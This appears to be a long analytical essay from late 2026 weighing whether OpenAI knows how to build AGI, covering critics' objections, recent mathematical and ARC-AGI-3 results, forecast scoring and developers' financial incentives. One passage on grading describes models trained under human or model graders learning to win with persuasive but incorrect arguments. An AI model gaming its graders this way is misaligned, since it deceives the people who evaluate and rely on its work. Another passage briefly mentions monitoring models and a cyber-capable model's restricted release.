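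It is unclear what the respondents took "current approaches" to include. Reasoning models had been public for only about half a year, so someone thinking of ever larger pretraining runs could answer "unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning and agents to lead to AGI. The survey also predates the results of 2026, which surprised even forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters were still predicting a proof for 2035 a week before AI helped to prove the hypothesis. The survey reliably shows how sceptical the field was in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. A percentage also doesn't show why respondents were sceptical. Five prominent critics have explained their reasons in enough detail to compare with what has happened since.

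### Hard theorems and easy questions

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts its length at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At a dinner the night before the release, someone asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line. The volunteers who maintain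 Lean's mathematical library have since verified the full proof.

It was one of many such results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists others from the same ten days, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic complexity. A 16-year-old student also solved several combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline that she ran from her laptop. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

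In the same month, Google researchers tested 18 models on questions that people find easy (Kelly et al., 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They built 544 of these questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

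These results are consistent because the tasks have different requirements. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and failed attempts waste only computing time. Someone who uses AI to process invoices needs nearly all of them to be right and may not notice the errors. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The mathematics of 2026 is evidence that the best performance is very good, but an employee's job also depends on the worst. The exam probably makes the worst performance look somewhat worse than it is in ordinary use, because its questions are based on known failures.

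### Learning an unfamiliar task

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued since 2019 that people confuse intelligence with skill. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task. Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a new skill, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A model could therefore pass every existing exam and still fail at a job unlike anything in its training. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, uses this idea to define AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

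If Chollet is right about language models, they should fail at simple puzzles that are truly new to them, and bigger models should not do much better. His ARC-AGI tests are meant to check this. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gave the best score in the 2025 competition as 24% and argued that the leading models' reasoning was still limited by what their training had covered. ARC Prize (2025) also wrote that AGI still needed new ideas.

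ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is harder. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. People can solve all the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in the spring. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures.

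The scores then rose very quickly. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard scaffolding | Developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
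| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model keeps between moves. Under the standard scaffolding, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the developer's settings, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6's low score puzzled the company until it made this change. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official rules, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the developer's settings.

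ARC Prize needs the standard column to compare companies on equal terms. The other column seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player doesn't forget her train of thought after every move. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it was efficient by the test's measure. Under the standard scaffolding, a full run cost less at the highest reasoning setting (about $26,000) than at the medium one (about $48,000), because Astra needed fewer moves.

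There are still reasons for caution. The test counts actions within a game but not the enormous amount of training beforehand, which Chollet's definition would take into account. Narrow methods can also do surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored 24%, although on the private set. Nobody would call a model that small generally intelligent, so a high score does not prove general intelligence.

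Even so, the version of Chollet's objection that he tested no longer holds, because language models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a modest number of moves. His foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Some will see that as moving the goalposts. The statistician Olle Häggström made that complaint about a colleague who told him, days after the Riemann proof, that AI lacked creativity because it had never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, finds this ridiculous. He is right if it is meant as a test of human-level ability, since hardly any human has posed such a question. But researchers routinely have to choose good questions on a smaller scale, and it is reasonable to test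 whether AI can do that.

### Learning on the job

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made a related objection in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that language models don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee becomes valuable over months, as she learns what her clients care about and which of her mistakes matter. A language model's weights don't change while it works, so it doesn't build up this kind of experience. A user can write better instructions, but Patel thinks this is a poor substitute. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending him away and giving written notes on his mistakes to the next student, which wouldn't produce a saxophonist however many notes were written.

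Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. In December 2025 he noted that developers were paying for training material to teach models particular office skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He asked why they would do this if they expected to have a system soon that could learn such skills by itself. He expected early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought it would take another five to ten years to match human learning.

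The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results also bear on this objection because they depend heavily on memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. It then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code into files, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up and restarts. No weights are trained on the test games. The winning paper in the same competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, describes a model that could use code to search a complete history of what it had seen and done.

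This is close to the note-passing that Patel thought couldn't work, and it works well for these games, perhaps because the rules of a game are easy to write down. Much of what an employee learns is also easy to write down, such as which supplier is always late or how the boss wants reports laid out. Other skills, such as sensing that a negotiation is going badly, are harder to put into writing, as playing the saxophone is. A written memory should therefore help AI more in some jobs than in others. It might help a lot, since large organisations already rely on written records to keep working when staff leave.

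But the competition agents had nine hours, while Patel was writing about months. Over months, notes pile up, contradict one another and go out of date, and the agent needs a way to tell which are reliable. The results of 2026 weaken Patel's objection because they show that a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal within one long task, but they don't yet show that it would do a job better in its sixth month than in its first.

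### New research ideas

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist and now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the age of scaling, companies could count on better results from scaling up the same recipe. He thought that age was ending and that progress would again depend on ideas.

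Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do. He described one student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for a hundred hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first, but more extreme. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

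Language models train on far more language than children hear. By the age of thirteen a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. A developer might reply that it trains a model only once and then a billion people can use it. That is a good reply where data is plentiful, but a weaker one for a rare disease, a new kind of machine or the internal workings of one company, where there may be only a few examples to learn from.

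Sutskever was right that ideas would matter. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains at Anthropic to better algorithms, and the fast progress in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 may have come from a backlog of research. However, the companies came up with those ideas themselves, so Sutskever's correct forecast does little to weaken Altman's claim. The mathematical results also count against the comparison with the over-trained student. Nobody can memorise the solution to an unsolved problem, and the problems on djbinder's list are too varied for one memorised trick to have solved them all. A sceptic could still answer that the problems all belong to one subject, in which the models have had an extraordinary amount of practice.

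Sutskever's objection is that models need too much training for each new skill. None of these results measures that, so the objection stands for now. It is a serious problem for the stronger reading of Altman's claim, that OpenAI already had the complete method. On the weaker reading, the two disagree mainly about how long it will take to find the missing parts. Sutskever's forecast is also hard to refute, because he expects steady improvement with something missing, and almost any result short of AGI would fit that.

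### The physical world

Yann LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build a different kind of AI.

LeCun's argument starts from the difference between text and other data, such as video. A model that predicts text chooses from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens and can give each one a probability. A model cannot do this for the next second of a video, because the number of possible images is practically unlimited. Most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is also unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun wants systems, which he calls world models, that learn to ignore such detail and predict only what matters, including the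 consequences of their own actions. He thinks a machine without a world model cannot plan in the physical world, even if it can write well about it.

LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026; roughly, "'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: the next generation of AI must understand the real world"). He argued that language models do well at programming and mathematics because those consist of predictable sequences. But nobody has built a robot that can do a new task without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. LeCun's explanation is that she already has a world model, built over sixteen years of learning how objects move, and needs only to learn the controls.

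LeCun has also used a simpler argument, which has held up poorly. If a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each token and cannot recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand tokens and about 0.005% for ten thousand, so long chains of thought should almost always fail. But reasoning models can recover. They often notice a mistake and go back, and a proof checker catches those they miss. A correct proof of 17.4 million lines is a clear counterexample to the argument.

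The ARC-AGI-3 results are a more interesting challenge to LeCun. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote the rules as logic and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. So a system built around a language model can construct a world model when it needs one, at least for a small world with clear rules. Everyday settings such as a kitchen are much less orderly. In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text, as one would expect if LeCun is right that seeing is the harder problem.

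Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so machines can handle some physical work. But the taxis took years and huge amounts of driving data to develop, and they still keep to approved areas. LeCun's objection therefore still holds for physical work. He has been wrong about how far language models could go without a body, and his objection is much weaker if AGI is defined as covering only work at a computer, but OpenAI's charter doesn't limit AGI in that way. OpenAI could also answer that AI systems doing research will invent the world models LeCun wants. If they do, LeCun will have been right that world models were needed, and OpenAI will have been right about how to develop them.

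### Unreliable generalisation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and become unpredictable on less similar ones. In his view, more data widens the range of cases they handle well but doesn't remove the limit. He therefore expects odd mistakes to persist in every new model, and he expects progress to be fastest where older, rule-based software can catch them. Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with such software.

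When OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had disclosed so little that outsiders knew neither the procedure nor the failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be checked, "with no generality whatsoever".

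In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but did not think it changed the picture, for several reasons. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. The two relied on Lean and its library mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics written by many people over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. The proof was equivalent to 250,000 pages, and no one had yet learned a new technique from it. Marcus compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a great feat of brute force that led to little else.

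Some of these objections are stronger than others. The complaint about length was out of date within three days, when a version of only 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that version with his own computer checks. Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered, but he has written that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. VentureBeat's account of the school student suggests that lesser problems no longer need an exceptional mathematician, although VentureBeat agrees with Marcus that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies.

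The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about tax, and nobody built it for number theory. It is fair to ask whether Claude's success in mathematics carries over to other fields, but it is clearly a general system.

Humanity's First Exam gives Marcus better support, because it shows that the best models in the world sometimes fail questions that most people would find trivial. But it doesn't establish why they fail. A model that made random errors on 3% of its attempts would get five attempts in a row right on about 86% of questions, which is the average that the top five models achieved. A user can reduce random errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this won't help if the model reliably fails whenever a question is reworded in a particular way.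 Marcus's theory is about the second kind of failure, and a single score that combines repeated attempts with reworded questions can't separate the two.

His objection is now weaker. Even with a proof checker, a system that generalised as poorly as he has often suggested would not have solved a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics in half a year, because a checker can only reject bad ideas and something else has to supply the good ones. He is still right that the models are less reliable than their best work suggests. His remaining argument, that mathematics is a special case, deserves a closer look.

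### Answers that no program can check

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every thousand attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. A proof checker can then identify a correct one. Without a checker, the same model still produces about five correct proofs on average, but the user can't tell which ones they are. A user who picks an attempt at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a correct proof.

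Picking out rare correct answers from many attempts requires a checker that almost never accepts a wrong one. If 100 out of 100,000 attempts are correct, a checker that accepts all the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones would accept 999 wrong answers, so only about 9% of what it accepted would be right. Human reviewers of business plans or medical theories surely make more mistakes than that. Lean is useful because it makes practically none, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly.

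Training has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model graded by a proof checker can only score well by being right, but a model graded by a person or another model can also score well by being persuasive. Over a long training run, it will learn to make arguments that persuade without being correct. Some work can hardly be graded at all. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract better. A negotiator learns the outcome of one negotiation, perhaps months later, and never learns what would have happened if she had asked for more.

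The case for expecting some carry-over is still quite good. To find a proof, a model has to break a problem into parts, notice when an approach is failing and try another, and these habits are useful nearly everywhere. The best models also usually get easy questions right without a proof checker, as the single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam show. Much valuable work can be tested too, though less strictly than a proof. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann result to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI itself. He is probably right about the large share of AI research that engineers can measure, but less clearly right about choosing research directions.

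So success in mathematics makes success elsewhere more likely, but how much more depends on how well those habits transfer, which mathematical results alone can't show. To find out, experts have to judge work that no program can grade, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. Such tests are slow and expensive. METR's two tasks of this kind, on which the models did poorly, are a very small sample.

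## How far to trust the developers' confidence

Expert tests of that kind take months, and in the meantime the developers see results that nobody else does. When Altman wrote *Reflections*, he could look at unreleased models and internal test scores, while his readers had only what OpenAI chose to publish. Readers could still ask how the developers' earlier forecasts had turned out and what he stood to gain by sounding sure. Private evidence also tends to come out eventually, and then anyone can compare it with the claim.

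Some of the evidence from that winter is now public. OpenAI's pretraining figures, published in November 2026, were nearly flat around the time Altman wrote. Nolan mentioned press reports in January 2025 that the big laboratories had hit a wall in improving their models, and those reports were about right for OpenAI's pretraining. Altman's confidence probably came mainly from the reasoning models, and OpenAI had already announced the strongest of them, o3, in December 2024. So outsiders may have been missing less information than they thought.

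The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown was also more guarded. Less than two weeks after *Reflections*, he wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". He believed that o1 was a new way of scaling up AI and that the company was still early in using it. That sounds like a promising research programme, which fits the weaker reading of Altman's claim.

### Scoring a forecast

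Scoring a forecast requires a date, a probability and an event defined clearly enough for people to agree on whether it happened. In his latest forecast, from November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The date and probability are clear, but the event is less clear because people would still have to agree on a test of what a typical person can do.

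A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg will score (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12, if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, and (0.65 − 0)², or about 0.42, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

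The formula penalises exaggeration, so a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability he believes. Suppose Legg believed 65% but said 90% to sound bolder. He would score 0.01 if he turned out right and 0.81 if he turned out wrong. By his own estimate of the odds, his average score would be 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81, or 0.29, which is worse than the 0.23 he could expect by saying 65%.

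One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events that even a perfect forecaster gives a 65% chance will fail to happen about one time in three. A long series of forecasts helps, or failing that, an old forecast. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. DeepMind was then a small start-up and few investors cared about AGI, so his present view is hard to dismiss as a product of the AI boom.

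Nobody can do this arithmetic for "confident we know how to build AGI". Even if "confident" means 90%, the claim has no date and no agreed event, so there is no outcome to subtract from 0.9. Readers could have held Altman to his forecast if he had instead given an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, an OpenAI system would outperform professionals at most tasks in a named list of occupations, as judged by an outside organisation.

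### How the dated forecasts have turned out

Developers have made other statements that come with dates, though few include a probability.

| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly right, mainly in software |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Late; over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
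| Altman: systems that can work out new insights are likely | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Right |
| OpenAI: an AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | On time, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Altman: OpenAI could have an internal system at the level of AGI | August 2026 | End of 2026 | Open |
| Legg: 65% chance of Minimal AGI | November 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |

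The forecast about agents is hard to score because Altman wrote "may", which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. If no agents had appeared, a 5% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 60% forecast 0.36. Programmers did begin handing real work to agents in 2025, using products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Change came more slowly outside software development. To do ordinary office work, an agent needs to operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic offered an early version of this in 2024, but Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that in September 2026 it was still not a mainstream part of most people's computer work. Altman's prediction was right for some software teams but at least a year early for companies in general.

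Amodei was more specific, saying in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Read plainly, he was talking about code in general, and six months was much too short. By October 2025 he said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). So Amodei was right about where programming was heading, and his own company reached that point well before most others.

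However, AI can write a large share of a company's code without replacing any human work. If engineers write as much as before and an AI system adds nine times as much, the AI's share is 90%. This may explain part of Anthropic's figure, because the company also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much themselves as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be about 98%. In fact, engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing line by line, so AI has clearly changed the job. But neither figure measures how much the company's output of useful software has grown.

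OpenAI's AI research intern is the best example of a developer meeting a target date. In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals, the intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September 2026, he said it had reached the first goal a few weeks earlier. As evidence, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, said on stage that its models now complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help and have helped to solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

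A third sounds about right for an intern, since few interns could solve day-long research problems alone every time. But OpenAI set the goal, chose what would count as an intern and announced the result. Altman also now described the target as something the company had predicted, though a year earlier it was a goal that OpenAI might well miss. If a company calls its targets predictions only after meeting them, its record will look better than it is.

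Developers have also sometimes been too cautious. In *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights. AI results in mathematics in 2026 have gone further than he predicted. Even so, he did not expect an unreleased OpenAI system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as soon as it did, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Independent forecasters, who had no financial stake in the developers, did worse on mathematics, as their forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis showed.

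There are too few cases to be sure, but the developers seem better at forecasting what their models will do inside their own companies than how quickly everyone else will use them. This somewhat supports Altman's claim about AGI, which concerns what OpenAI can build, but counts against his forecasts about the workforce.

Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 is also about what OpenAI itself will build. ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* (roughly, "OpenAI is a step away from general AI") reports that he said the company could create an internal system at the level of AGI by then. The date is firm, but outsiders may never see the system, and Altman has not named a test it must pass. In his September interview with Fortune, he accepted a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter and then complained of too much focus on "the pedantic: Are we there?" Having just put a date on AGI,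 he can hardly call it pedantic to ask whether it has arrived, even if it is reasonable to care more about what a system can do than about what to call it. The goal for March 2028 will be easier to judge if OpenAI publishes some of its automated researcher's work and explains how much help people gave.

### The "AGI era"

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman went further than Altman had, telling reporters, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI, and said that future observers might look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Nobody can check today whether they will. Siegler points out that Brockman and Altman were both trying to describe the moment in hindsight while it was still happening.

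Forlini reports that Brockman conceded he was wrong to expect AGI to come in one big moment, and that he says it has instead come in bits and pieces. If he is right, dated forecasts of AGI are harder to score, because each person can pick a different piece as the decisive one. Fixing the threshold in advance would help, and Legg has at least described Minimal AGI in a way that people could turn into a test.

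The evidence at the launch consisted largely of test scores. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It also lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with OpenAI's own memory settings; the average human tester gets 48%. These are remarkable results, but the ARC-AGI-3 score set Astra apart less than it seemed to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia had recently got 100% on that test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by adding elaborate memory and tools, although the model alone scored about 30%.

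TechRepublic also noticed that Astra's launch materials did not include a result from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. In GDPval, experts compare a model's output with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI had used the test to promote GPT-5.2 in December 2025, reporting that experts rated the model's work as good as the professional's or better in about 71% of comparisons. The omission is odd because OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, and its president said on launch day that AGI had arrived.

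The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, because OpenAI may have thought the test had become too easy to be informative, or may not have finished running it. A high score wouldn't have settled the matter either, since GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks, and much paid work is neither well specified nor done at a computer. Still, Brockman's announcement claimed much more than the published tests could support, which he partly acknowledged by calling it his personal belief.

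### What developers gain by sounding confident

A frontier developer has to pay for chips and electricity years before it earns the money back, so it needs investors who believe in its future. In October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion (Microsoft, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. It can keep that commitment only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying money, and both are more likely if people expect it to build AGI.

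A public share sale would strengthen this motive. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) links to a story about OpenAI and Anthropic both moving towards such sales, although Altman said in late September that he had no timeline for one. Confidence also helps with recruitment. Researchers who can choose their employer may prefer the company that looks most likely to reach AGI first, and those already there have a reason to stay. ZN.ua notes that Altman made his August forecast while OpenAI was dealing with executive departures, security problems and the loss of its lead. A chief executive in that position has good reason to tell people that the goal is close.

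A share sale also makes some kinds of exaggeration riskier. Under American law, investors can sue a company that misstates important facts in the documents it uses to sell shares, but courts usually treat vague optimism as harmless "puffery". Anthropic's figure for how much of its code Claude writes is a factual statement in a securities filing, so the company had good reason to get it right. A blog post expressing confidence about AGI carries much less legal risk. The code figure therefore deserves more trust, even though a company can profit from both kinds of statement.

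For years OpenAI also had a strong contractual incentive to reach AGI early, or to persuade people that it had. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to what came next.

The contract was still in force when Altman wrote *Reflections*. By then it reportedly defined AGI by profits, so a confident blog post could not have released OpenAI from its obligations. But the post might have helped in negotiations. If Microsoft came to believe that AGI was close, it would value its rights less and have more reason to accept new terms. Altman therefore had an incentive to sound confident, though there is no public evidence that he had this in mind.

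The companies then changed the terms twice. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. So OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI, but its own judgment was no longer enough.

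In April 2026 the two companies removed the link between AGI and these payments. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

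Tech Trenches, a blog critical of OpenAI, counts 129 days between the April agreement and Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", and suggests that the company's use of "AGI" depends on its financial interests. The timing gives this some support, but the change in the contract removed one motive to exaggerate, because OpenAI no longer saves anything by declaring AGI. Brockman's statement was therefore less self-interested than it would have been a year earlier. But he and other executives were also freer to use the term without proof, because OpenAI no longer has to convince a panel before such a declaration has any effect.

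### How much weight an insider's word deserves

People who trust the developers reply that insiders know more, and know it sooner. They see a model months before the public does, and they know which experiments have failed. For example, OpenAI's executives knew about the Navier–Stokes result before anyone outside did, and a sceptic who relied on the models public at the time would have been badly out of date. Supporters say that when someone at OpenAI expresses confidence, it may be the first sign of something the public will see months later.

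This is a good argument, but insiders can misjudge even their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR randomly decided whether 16 programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about AI today. But it shows that skilled people with direct experience and nothing to sell can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

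Supporters also point to statements that have cost the developers something, since a company is less likely to give up money for a claim it doesn't believe. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "critical", the first time it had given a model that rating, and released a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. It could have made Astra sound powerful without limiting what it could sell. In late September it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Altman described as slightly worse on a few evaluations. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has said the company would hold off on scaling up its models if they became too hard to monitor.

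OpenAI lost potential sales when it restricted Astra and shelved its successor, although Forlini reports that Astra's limited first release also gave the company time to add computing capacity, so that delay was partly convenient. Pachocki's promise will cost OpenAI nothing until the company has to keep it. Altman's warning that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", which International Business Times quotes, commits the company to even less, and many customers and investors find a product more appealing when they are warned that it may be too powerful. The decisions to restrict Astra and shelve its successor are good evidence that OpenAI takes its own safety tests seriously and that Astra's abilities are real, but much weaker evidence that the company knows how to get from Astra to AGI.

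Altman has sometimes tried to lower expectations. Two weeks after *Reflections*, he denied rumours of a secret AGI and told his followers on X to cut their expectations by "100x". Someone interested only in hype might have let the rumours spread for the free publicity. But Nolan reports that the rumours were partly based on teasers that OpenAI's own employees had posted, and Altman mentioned in the same message that the company had "cool stuff" on the way. His request was honest, but it was also sensible marketing, because customers who expect too much will be disappointed even by a good product.

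A claim can still be true when the speaker has a motive to exaggerate. An umbrella seller who says it is going to rain may well be right. How far a claim should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that a company knows how to build AGI. A company with nothing to gain might announce its confidence 80% of the time if it did know how, and only 10% of the time if it didn't. The announcement is then eight times as likely if the claim is true, so the reader should raise the estimate to about 89%.

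Now suppose the company needs investors. It might make the announcement 95% of the time if it knew how to build AGI, and 70% of the time if it didn't. The announcement is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the reader should move from 50% to about 58%. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the reader's starting estimate. The need for investors makes the announcement weaker evidence, but the announcement should lower the reader's estimate only if the company would be *more* likely to make it when it didn't know how.

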